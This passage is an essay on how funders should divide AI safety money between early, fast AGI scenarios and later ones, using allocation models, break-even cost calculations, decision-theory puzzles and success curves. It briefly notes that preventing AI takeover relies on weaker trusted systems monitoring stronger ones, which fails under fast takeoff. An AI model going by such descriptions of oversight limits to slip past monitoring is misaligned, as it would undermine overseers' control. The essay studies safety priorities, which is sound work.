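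The essay shows that η depends on how many good opportunities there are compared with mediocre ones. If a few projects are far better than the rest, the first grants achieve most of what is possible and η is high. If there are many mediocre projects, η is low, because a funder can keep spending without returns falling much. In a reply, Cotton-Barratt says he still leans towards his original assumption about the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. But he says funding research might be different, since a funder who advertises can always find more mediocre research to pay for. This suggests that a donor should use a lower η than a researcher choosing what to work on, and so should lean less towards the early case.

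### Dividing a budget

The models give the value of only the first extra unit of work, so a funder with a large budget also needs a rule for dividing it. With logarithmic returns, and with today's work equally relevant to both cases, the value of one more unit is proportional to:

probability of the case / total work on the case

The funder should put each unit into the case where this figure is higher. Each unit raises the total work on that case and lowers its figure, until the figures for the two cases are equal. The funder should then keep them equal, which requires total work on each case, including other people's, to be proportional to its probability.

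Suppose the early case has a probability of 10% and the late one 90%. Other people will do 100 units of work on the early case and 2,000 on the late one. Before the funder spends anything, the figures are:

- Early: 0.10 / 100 = 0.00100
- Late: 0.90 / 2,000 = 0.00045

The early case has priority until its total reaches about 222 units. A budget of 100 would bring that total to only 200, so all of it should go to the early case.

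A budget of 300 is enough to make the figures equal. Total work would be 2,400 units, and a tenth of that is 240. Others are supplying 100 of those 240 units, so the funder should spend 140 on the early case and the other 160 on the late one. With a budget of 1,000, the early case would get 210 and the late one 790.

In this example, the small funder should spend everything on a scenario with a 10% chance, while the largest should spend about a fifth of its budget on it, even though they have the same beliefs and goals. The first 122 units correct the field's neglect of the early case, and after that the funder should divide the rest in proportion to the probabilities. Several small funders who each reasoned like this without checking on the others could easily spend too much on the early case in total.

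Here too the answer depends on η. If η were 0.5, the late case would start with the higher expected return, and a budget of 300 would go entirely to it. If η were 2, the whole budget would go to the early case.

The example also treats every project as useful in only one case. Some projects would help in both, such as a better method for detecting when an AI system is lying. Once the funder has made the two figures equal, a project that is half as useful in each case as a specialised one is worth the same as a specialised one, and a project that is more than half as useful in both is worth more. Cotton-Barratt suggests a portfolio of separate efforts for the two cases instead of a single strategy for both, but a funder who follows that advice should still look for projects that help in both.

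### The models with 2026 forecasts

Since 2035 no longer counts as early for most forecasters, rerunning the models takes a new dividing line as well as new probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree before 2100, the experts put a 25% chance on it doing so by 2039. If "early" means by 2039, early AGI is therefore one-third as likely as late AGI.

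The table compares this with forecasts from the first section. The author calculated the probability ratios and results for 2026. These calculations still use the 2015 medians for relevance, total work and past work because there are no newer estimates.

| Source of the probabilities | Early case | p(S)/p(L) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2015 | by 2035 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
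| Ord | within five years | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | by 2039 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Greenblatt, in April | by the end of 2028 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| AI Futures Project, in November | before 2028 | 0.54 to 1.9 | 8 to 28 | 1.6 to 5.6 |

Ord's late case covers everything from five to a hundred years away, and he gives it about a 70% chance. For Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, the late case has whatever probability is left after the early case. The AI Futures figures are for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. They leave out deliberate slowdowns, so they are too high for a funder to use directly.

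The early case comes out ahead in the first model with every forecast in the table. The second model's results changed more. AI-later work was clearly better in 2015, but the two are now roughly equal on the middle forecasts. Because the rows use different definitions and dates, the table can't show which forecaster should care most about early AGI.

The same sort of people can also give very different probabilities depending on the question. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published this September. Researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. If AI-soon still meant "within twenty years", it would be at least as likely as AI-later, and the first model would give 15 or more. But when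 the survey asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098, which would imply a much lower probability for AI-soon. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

The other inputs are less well supported. I know of no current estimate of how much more relevant today's work is to early AGI, how much more work people will do if AGI comes late, or how past work divides between the two cases. The 2015 figures put the line between early and late AGI twenty years away. If early now means 2028, today's research should be more relevant to early AGI than the 2015 researchers supposed, because the systems will be so similar to current ones. People will also have less time to add to the total amount of research. Both changes would raise the first model's result.

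Cotton-Barratt notes that the correct input is the average of 1/r, where r is total work, rather than the average of r. The two can differ greatly. This matters more when the dividing line between early and late AGI is close, because the late case then includes AGI that arrives only slightly later, when people will have done only slightly more work.

In the growing field from the previous section, the total is 2,200 person-years after two years (the early case), about 7,400 after five and 187,000 after twenty. Suppose the late case is equally likely to mean five years or twenty. The plain average of the two late totals is 44 times the early total. Averaging 1/r instead gives a ratio of only 6.5, because the five-year scenario is nearly as neglected as the early case. This ratio is below the 2015 median of 10 and would reduce the result for Ord's probabilities from 4.3 to 2.8.

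Growth rates don't narrow the range much. Forethought says the effective altruism community, which includes many of the people and donors who work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over the eighteen years from 2027 to 2045, the lower rate would multiply its annual resources by about 6 and the higher one by about 56. Including governments and companies would probably make the ratio larger, while allowing for the chance that growth stalls would make it smaller. For a funder who already thinks early AGI has a 20% or 30% chance, a good estimate of this ratio would probably be more useful than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

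## How low can the probability be before the investment stops making sense?

A funder might agree that early work is a better use of money than late work and still doubt whether an unlikely scenario deserves any money at all. The answer depends on three probabilities:

- the chance that AGI arrives early and fast, which people often put somewhere between 1% and 25%
- the chance that this ends in catastrophe if the funder does nothing
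- the chance that the funder's money prevents the catastrophe, if there would otherwise be one

The third is usually by far the smallest. Multiplying all three gives the chance that the money averts a catastrophe. The investment breaks even when that chance, multiplied by the value of averting a catastrophe, equals the cost.

### A break-even calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley value preventing a catastrophe with the methods US agencies use for road safety and pollution. Agencies look at what people pay to avoid small risks of death and infer what saving one life is worth on average. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is about $7 million.

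Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. Each one-in-a-million reduction is therefore worth $646 million after discounting.

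Suppose the funder is considering a $100 million programme of safety research for an early and fast takeoff. It breaks even if it has about a 1 in 6.5 million chance of averting a catastrophe. Suppose also that:

- an early and fast takeoff has a 10% chance
- it has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe without the programme, which is Ord's estimate for AGI at any date this century or soon after
- the programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing that catastrophe (an invented figure)

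10% × 20% × 0.01% = 0.0002%, or two in a million

Two reductions of one in a million each are worth about $1.3 billion, thirteen times the cost. With the other two inputs unchanged, the programme breaks even at a probability of about 0.8% for the early scenario, so it is just worth funding at 1% but not at 0.5%.

The estimate is conservative because it leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone born after the decade ends. It also discounts the benefit for ten years, although the early scenario would come sooner.

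But a private donor may have better uses for the money than a government agency does. Riley Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, gives the example of a £1,500 donation for mosquito nets, which would very likely save a life. At about $2,000 a life, $100 million would save 50,000 people. To save as many in expectation by preventing 5 billion deaths, the programme would need a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. This is 65 times as demanding as the government's test, and the early scenario would need a probability of 50% to meet it. A donor who counts only people alive today could reasonably buy the nets instead.

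### How much would an economist spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should spend on reducing this risk. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

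In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and a one-off risk of extinction comes at the end of a fixed period. In slightly simplified notation, the risk that remains after spending is:

remaining risk = δ × [1 − φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^G)]

- **δ** (delta) is the risk with no spending, 1% in Jones's baseline.
- **φ** (phi) is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, which he sets at half.
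- **ξ** (xi) is the share of that removable part that a full year's GDP would remove, also half.
- **G** is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

Jones assumes a ten-year period, values a life at $10 million, and gives no weight to future generations. He looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the consumption it replaces. His answer is 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

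Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the simulations gave 1% or more. A third gave zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best level of spending falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that even a 1% probability justifies action on an economically large scale.

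However, Jones appears to make a mistake in the units. He counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but he seems to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The risk falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

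Counting all ten years, the best level of spending would be zero in the baseline case and in most of the simulated cases. In the baseline case, the initial risk must be above about 2.4% to justify any spending, and at 5% the best level would be about 8% of GDP a year. So very large budgets could still be justified, but a 1% risk doesn't justify them on Jones's baseline assumptions about what money can achieve.

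Those assumptions are much more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley's. They propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war, and expect this to lower the combined risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion (about 1.3% of a year's GDP) would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.004 percentage points.

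Neither assumption rests on much data. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think it would, and their best estimate is five times that. At most $10 billion of the money goes to AI safety and governance, and they don't estimate the effect of that part separately. It would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself.

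### What can $100 million change?

The table shows the break-even probability under four assumptions about how much the funder's $100 million programme could achieve. In every row, as before, the early scenario has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe without the programme, and a one-in-a-million reduction in catastrophe risk is worth Shulman and Thornley's $646 million.

| Assumption about the programme | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe | Break-even probability of the early scenario |
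|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 4.4% | 0.002% |
| The invented figure above | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, scaled down | 1 in 74,000 | 5.7% |
| Jones's baseline, scaled down | 1 in 890,000 | 69% |

The first row uses the hidden-threshold model from the previous section, in which a solution takes between 100 and 100,000 person-years of work. It assumes that other people do 2,200 person-years before an early and fast takeoff, and that this isn't enough. At $250,000 per person-year, the programme adds another 400. The chance that this extra work reaches the threshold is ln(2,600/2,200) / ln(100,000/2,200), or 4.4%.

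For the third row, the package reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, about 5% of the 1.85% risk per decade that Shulman and Thornley assume, and $100 million is 1/4,000 of its cost. The last row applies Jones's formula to the same $100 million.

The chance that the programme works differs by a factor of about 40,000 between the first row and the last. Forecasts of the early scenario's probability range from 1% to 25%, a factor of only 25. Yet people often publish carefully argued forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and hardly any estimates of how much a given safety programme would change the outcome.

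The first row is almost certainly too optimistic, because it assumes that the funder can turn $100 million into useful researchers within two years, that they all work on the part of the problem that matters, and that AI companies adopt what they find. The last row is probably too pessimistic for a small field. In Jones's formula, the first $100 million does little more good than any other $100 million in a budget of trillions, but a field of about 1,100 people still has many obvious things to try.

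The two middle rows look more plausible. A 10% chance of early AGI passes the government's test in both, while a 1% chance passes only in the second row, and narrowly. So for a government that values only its own citizens, the lowest probability that justifies the investment is somewhere around 1% to 5%. It could be far lower for someone who has found an exceptionally good project.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

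In the worked example, the programme has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a very small probability by a very large benefit, and philosophers have a standard story about why.

In Nick Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because the larger the promised sum, the less likely the mugger is to have it.

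The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Something is wrong with the reasoning that leads Pascal to give the mugger his wallet, but it's hard to say what. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, which would allow Pascal to refuse.

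A rule that ignores improbable outcomes needs a cut-off, and any cut-off causes problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who follow such a rule become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Their choices also depend on how they divide up the possibilities. For example, a funder who ignores any probability below 1% would take seriously a 10% chance of AGI within two years, but would ignore the same forecast if it were split into 24 monthly chances of about 0.4% each. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either back to verdicts like Pascal's or to circular preferences.

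Fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of a big enough benefit to a modest benefit for certain. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts this uncomfortable conclusion, arguing that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down trades that look clearly good, and may have to let a choice today depend on remote events that it can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

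Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, notes that, with a few weak assumptions, it implies that any chance of infinite value is better than any finite benefit, even a certain one. A fanatic would then have to spend their life looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, and ordinary good causes would hardly matter.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every answer to this question has implausible implications. In the paper's example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal.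 After 50,000 trades, her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

Any theory about such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. She takes all the trades.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. She stops at some trade, although the next one offers vastly more at almost the same odds.
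- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

If the theory isn't timid, there is always another trade worth taking, and a finite number of trades can make the probability as low as one likes. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Maximising expected value is reckless unless there is an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, in which case it is timid.

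A funder can prepare for early AGI without settling this dispute. Even a 1% chance of an early and fast takeoff isn't tiny, and neither is the chance that it would go badly. The worry about tiny probabilities applies only to the chance that one programme prevents the catastrophe. That chance is small enough to make the product of all three small too.

Even so, two in a million is far larger than one in 10 quadrillion. Wearing a seat belt on one short drive lowers the chance of death by much less than two in a million, yet few people think it irrational to wear one. A programme's chance is small partly because it is one part of a much larger effort. If 1,000 such programmes together had a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would be odd to ignore each of them because its share was only 1 in 10,000.

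The benefit in the calculation is also fixed, because it depends on the number of Americans. The mugger can name any number he likes to overcome Pascal's doubts, but supporters of a weak research proposal can't. The entry on *Pascal's mugging* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki describes a reply to the mugger. If the chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people is only about 1 in 10ⁿ, a bigger promise is proportionally less believable, so its expected value stays the same. The entry adds that the puzzle doesn't appear to affect the value of high-stakes causes.

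The worry becomes serious when the benefit includes everyone who might ever live. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story with a mugger who appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic. With trillions of possible future lives at stake, a project with a one in a billion chance of saving them can look better than saving a village. If the possible future is large enough, no probability is too low to justify the investment, so it no longer helps to look for a break-even point.

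Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting almost only the present generation's interests. An argument that puts overwhelming weight on future people would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefits of their package would still exceed its cost if the remaining years counted for nothing.

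### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every day, but AGI has never arrived. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that no global catastrophe of the size they define has ever happened, so they can't work from long-run frequencies. They also note that machine-learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions were worded slightly differently.

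The acceleration of 2026 looked very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's own model. If the people who know most about the subject can be that surprised, a funder shouldn't treat the difference between 8% and 12% as meaningful.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord replies that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the forecast they prefer. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because experts find that credible too. That would be irresponsible, and so would ignoring early AGI because a later date is also credible. Ord also doesn't think officials can wait for the experts to agree, since the uncertainty probably won't go away until events are upon them.

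The volcano example assumes that the mayor has a trustworthy estimate of the probability, 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has such an estimate for AI. Yet a decision to spend nothing also depends on a guess that the probability is below the break-even point.

A funder also only needs to know whether the probability of the early scenario is above the break-even point, not its precise value. If the programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the break-even probability is 0.8%, so someone who puts the early scenario at 3% and someone who puts it at 25% should both fund it. If the chance is 1 in 74,000, the break-even probability is 5.7%, and only the second person should. Shulman and Thornley similarly write that it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value.

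The objection is stronger against the third probability. Everyone will eventually know whether AGI came by 2029, so forecasters will get better or lose credibility. But nobody will ever observe what would have happened without a particular research programme, so estimates of its effect can stay wrong for decades.

How reliable an estimate needs to be also depends on what it is used for. A foundation that spends its own money on research can act on a rough guess, because the worst likely result is wasted money. A government that bans a kind of AI system forces its guess on people who disagree, so it should have better evidence. Doubts about the estimate are therefore a stronger argument against drastic regulation than against funding more safety teams.

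### Should a few people just keep watch?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was more sceptical in an online exchange in about 2019. He accepted that a few people should work on any problem that society will eventually have to solve, so that somebody is tracking it and can tell everyone else when it gets close. But AI safety researchers were asking for much more than that, and he saw no good reason to give it to them.

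Part of Hanson's argument was that AGI was nowhere near. Someone quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within ten years and about 35% within twenty. Hanson called these predictions crazy and extreme, and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that if this trend continued, full AGI was a long way off.

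He also distrusted the people asking for money, because researchers in most fields say that their field deserves more. He thought outsiders should want better evidence than the researchers' word. He also thought that progress on most problems depends on the total resources people devote to them, regardless of when. If a funder can invest today's money and have more to spend later, when the problem is clearer, it makes sense to wait.

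Other people in the exchange questioned whether waiting would work. Researchers can't save their working years for later the way a funder can save money. By the time a funder who waits is ready to spend, everyone else may also have money and good researchers may be scarce. Some problems require ideas that build on one another, and fifty average physicists wouldn't have found general relativity sooner than Einstein did.

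Hanson's advice to wait depends on a warning that comes early enough for people to act on it. He acknowledged that a sudden takeoff would give few visible signs beforehand and force people to prepare far ahead. So his case for waiting requires the early and fast scenario to be very improbable, not just less likely than a slow one. He considered a 15% chance within a decade extreme, but Ord, who is far from the most bullish forecaster today, gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. At probabilities that high, having only a few people watch for signs of takeoff wouldn't be enough.

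His point about self-interest still applies. Many estimates of how useful safety research is come from people who do it or fund it, and the break-even calculation is most sensitive to those estimates. A funder would do well to ask people with no stake in the field to estimate what a programme could change.

### What does a false alarm cost?

The break-even calculation counts the $100 million but not the damage if AGI doesn't come early and people conclude that the warnings were foolish. That can happen even if the investment was sound, and Cotton-Barratt notes that hindsight makes it worse. People will understand the technology better by then, and an event that had a 1% chance but didn't happen will seem to have been much less likely, perhaps impossible. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence about whether the decision was wise. A funder who pays for twenty unrelated precautions against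 5% risks should expect to need about one of them.

Cotton-Barratt worries that if work on early AI grows too large and conveys too much confidence, and AI then doesn't arrive early, it could be harder to get people to pay attention to the more likely late scenario. He thinks people can guard against this.

Ord sees a similar danger in naming a single year. Journalists often reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, although the scenario was meant as an illustration. He expects some people to treat the subject as discredited if 2027 passes without dramatic events. In one of his sketches of 2035, the people who warned about AI have lost much of their influence for this reason.

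Even a small loss of this kind could matter. In the logarithmic example, the programme adds 400 person-years to 2,200, which raises the total in the early case by 18%. Under logarithmic returns, percentage changes in the early and late totals can be compared directly. If the early case has a 10% chance and the late one 90%, and both are equally dangerous, a false alarm that reduced later work by only 2% would cancel the whole gain:

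- Gain if AGI comes early: 10% × 18% = 1.8%
- Loss if it comes late: 90% × 2% = 1.8%

A research programme by itself probably wouldn't do that much damage. If a team finds a better way to monitor AI systems in 2027, it will be useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045. A public campaign that tells legislators AGI will arrive by 2028 is much riskier, particularly if it leads to costly laws that later look pointless. So the funder should be more willing to pay for research on the basis of a 5% chance than for a campaign that presents that chance as a forecast, and should put the 5% in writing at the start.

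## What if the early scenarios are hopeless, or safe without help?

The return on extra safety work can be close to zero even when hardly anyone has worked on the problem. Suppose an AI company goes from human-level to vastly superhuman systems within three weeks in 2028, and nobody knows how to control them. One more safety team would probably be far too little to prevent a catastrophe. Or suppose today's training methods turn out to work well enough on such systems. The team would then have almost nothing left to fix.

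The assumption of logarithmic returns leaves out both possibilities. It implies that every doubling of work adds the same amount to the chance of success, which can't hold indefinitely because that chance can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Cotton-Barratt accepts this in his essay on problems of unknown difficulty, written for the Global Priorities Project, and offers the logarithmic model only as a description of local behaviour.

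### An S-shaped success curve

A curve that flattens at both ends avoids the problem:

P = w^k / (w^k + D^k)

- **P** is the chance of success, which here means avoiding catastrophe.
- **w** is all the work people do before they need the solution.
- **D** is the difficulty, measured as the amount of work that would give an even chance of success.
- **k** sets how steeply the chance rises around that amount.

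The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses this kind of curve to study how fast funders should spend.

Under this formula, the odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal (w/D)^k, so if k is 1, doubling the work doubles the odds. Doubling the odds raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 99% to 99.5%, a gain of 17 points in the middle of the curve and a point or less near the ends.

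*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a company building insecure drones. A security expert guesses that the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, and that tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That would make success five times as likely, but the chance would still be only 0.0005%. She would feel differently about a project that started with a 15% chance, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

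The gain from one more unit of work is the slope of the curve:

marginal return = k × P × (1 − P) / w

Dividing by w captures the argument from neglect. The new factor, P × (1 − P), is largest when P is 50% and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0% or 100%.

The table compares two versions of an early case with a later case that gets ten times as much work. All three have the same k, so the last column leaves it out.

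| Case | Work, w | Chance of success, P | Marginal return, divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, nearly hopeless | 1 | 2% | 0.0196 |
| Early, difficult | 1 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Later | 10 | 50% | 0.025 |

Neglect alone would give the early case a tenfold advantage. But if the early case has a 2% chance of success, an extra unit of work does slightly more good in the later case. If the chance is 20%, the early case's advantage is still more than sixfold. An early case with a 98% chance of success would have the same score, 0.0196, as one with a 2% chance, so a scenario that is safe without help is as poor a target as a hopeless one.

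These figures don't include how likely each case is. If there are only two cases, the early one is the better target when its probability is above about 14% if it is difficult, or above 56% if it is nearly hopeless. Under logarithmic returns, the threshold would be 9%. So someone who gives an early takeoff a 10% chance should focus on it under logarithmic returns, but not under this curve, even with a 20% chance of success.

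### How much should this change the argument?

In February 2017, a reader raised this problem in the comments on *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a 2014 essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. The reader asked whether the case for focusing on fast takeoffs depended on where each scenario lay on a success curve, and linked to a picture of the curve.

Cotton-Barratt replied that it did, but that the adjustment should be modest. No argument about the difficulty of AI safety seemed very robust to him, so he thought people should take a broad range of difficulties seriously. He found the curve plausible if the horizontal axis was logarithmic, with equal distances standing for equal multiples of work. In that case, he thought extra work would probably do more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle. To justify the same shape on an ordinary scale, people would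 need a very good understanding of the problem and good reason to be confident in it.

The formula above supports his claim about the shape. It gives a symmetrical S on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis the steepest point always comes before the chance of success reaches 50%. If k is 2, that point comes at 25%. If k is 1 or less, the curve is steepest at the start and is not S-shaped.

Whether the adjustment is modest depends on k, which can also measure how uncertain people are. In Cotton-Barratt's hidden-threshold model, D would be the middle estimate of the threshold. The more certain someone is of where the threshold lies, the higher the k they should use, because the chance of success then rises more sharply as work approaches D.

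The next table applies this to an early case with 1 unit of work and a later case with 10. Both cases have a difficulty D of 10, so the later case always has an even chance of success.

| k | 80% range for the work required | Chance of success in the early case | Early marginal return as a multiple of the later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 to 810 | 24% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 1.1 to 90 | 9% | 3.3 |
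| 2 | 3.3 to 30 | 1% | 0.39 |

If the range covers nearly four orders of magnitude, as in the top row, the early advantage falls only from 10 to about 7. It is still above 3 when the range covers about two orders of magnitude. But if people can narrow the range to a single order of magnitude, as in the bottom row, the early case becomes the worse target. In 2017 Cotton-Barratt had good reason to think nobody could narrow it that much. Researchers now have far more capable systems to study, but I doubt they could justify so narrow a range today either, because they still disagree about what a solution would involve.

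However, the reply deals only with uncertainty about how hard the problem is in general, and an early and fast takeoff might be harder than a late one for reasons of its own. With k at 1, an early case has a 2% chance of success if its difficulty is 49, which is about five times the difficulty of the later case. That isn't an extreme assumption, because, as Forethought points out, the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, and this works less well when capabilities rise quickly. If a new system is far more capable than every system people trust, they may need a different method.

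Other evidence suggests that early AGI could be easier to make safe. Developers train current systems on human writing, which gives them a detailed grasp of human values. Forethought thinks this may make it relatively easy to train these systems to act on those values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games would probably be much harder to teach. AGI is more likely to come from the current approach if it arrives early, so an early arrival may be easier to handle even if a fast takeoff is harder.

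A funder who is unsure how hopeless the early case is should average its marginal return over the plausible chances of success. If 2% and 20% seem equally likely, the average is about 0.09, more than three times the later case's 0.025. Even if the funder is 90% sure that 2% is right, the average is about 0.034. The early case loses the advantage it gets from neglect only if the funder is nearly certain that it is close to hopeless.

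*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* supports a similar default. It argues that one problem can be a hundred times as tractable as another only if the first is unusually tractable, returns are far from logarithmic, or the second has no feasible plan. So a person who dismisses early scenarios as hopeless should be able to explain why no plan could work in time, not just why success would be very difficult.

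### Opposite advice for optimists and pessimists

Two people can agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about which arrival dates to prepare for. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney lists two opposing inferences, among other considerations on both sides.

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should focus on early scenarios. If AI will probably turn out fine, much of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, when people are least prepared. Delaney calls this firefighting, and suggests that the median catastrophe might happen in a scenario earlier than 80% of the others.

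Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should focus on scenarios where AGI arrives late. If humanity survives, it will probably be because AGI took a long time to arrive, so work aimed at those scenarios is more likely to succeed. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs". The phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plans around drawing one. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommended it as an attitude for people who think humanity is losing.

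Both inferences can follow from the same formula. In this invented example, each person gives the early case a 20% chance, and the later case again gets ten times as much work.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if AGI comes early | 75% | 1% |
| Chance of success if AGI comes later | 98% | 30% |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | 6.6% | 76% |
| Better target for extra work | early, by 24 to 1 | later, by 8 to 1 |

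The last row multiplies the marginal return in each case by its probability. About three-quarters of the optimist's risk comes from the early case, where success is far from certain and little work has been done. Forethought similarly says that later arrivals probably carry less risk, so there is less for anyone to remove. For the pessimist, an extra team can hardly affect the early case, while the later one could turn out well or badly.

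The overall risk of catastrophe isn't enough to decide which case to work on. Consider a different kind of optimist, who thinks an early takeoff has only a 5% chance of happening. She puts the chance of success at 2% if it does happen and 98% if takeoff comes later. Her overall risk is 6.8%, almost the same as the first optimist's, and about 70% of it comes from the early case. But extra work does nearly twice as much good in the later case, because she can do very little about the early one.

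Pessimism also does not necessarily favour later dates. Suppose the pessimist thinks success has a 1% chance whenever AGI arrives. The term P × (1 − P) is then the same in both cases, so the comparison again depends on how neglected each one is. Even if the early case has a probability of only 20%, it is two and a half times as good a target. Delaney's second inference requires both a high risk of catastrophe and a belief that later scenarios offer a much better chance of success, perhaps because governments will have had time to agree limits on AI development.

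### Planning for cases that effort can decide

Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a talk at a London effective altruism conference on 20 May 2023. The slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, sort scenarios into three kinds by whether effort can change the outcome. In "bumper" scenarios, named after the rails that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, things go well whatever people do. In "waterfall" scenarios, catastrophe is unavoidable. In "tightrope" scenarios, people can avoid catastrophe if they act carefully. Garfinkel advises people who work on catastrophic safety risks to plan mostly as if they were in a tightrope scenario.

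In his write-up of the talk, which Garfinkel reviewed and judged essentially accurate, Alexander Saeri adds that the advice holds even if a tightrope scenario is unlikely. That is right for someone deciding what kind of safety work to do, because no plan makes a difference in the other scenarios. But a donor choosing between safety research and mosquito nets still has to consider how likely a tightrope scenario is.

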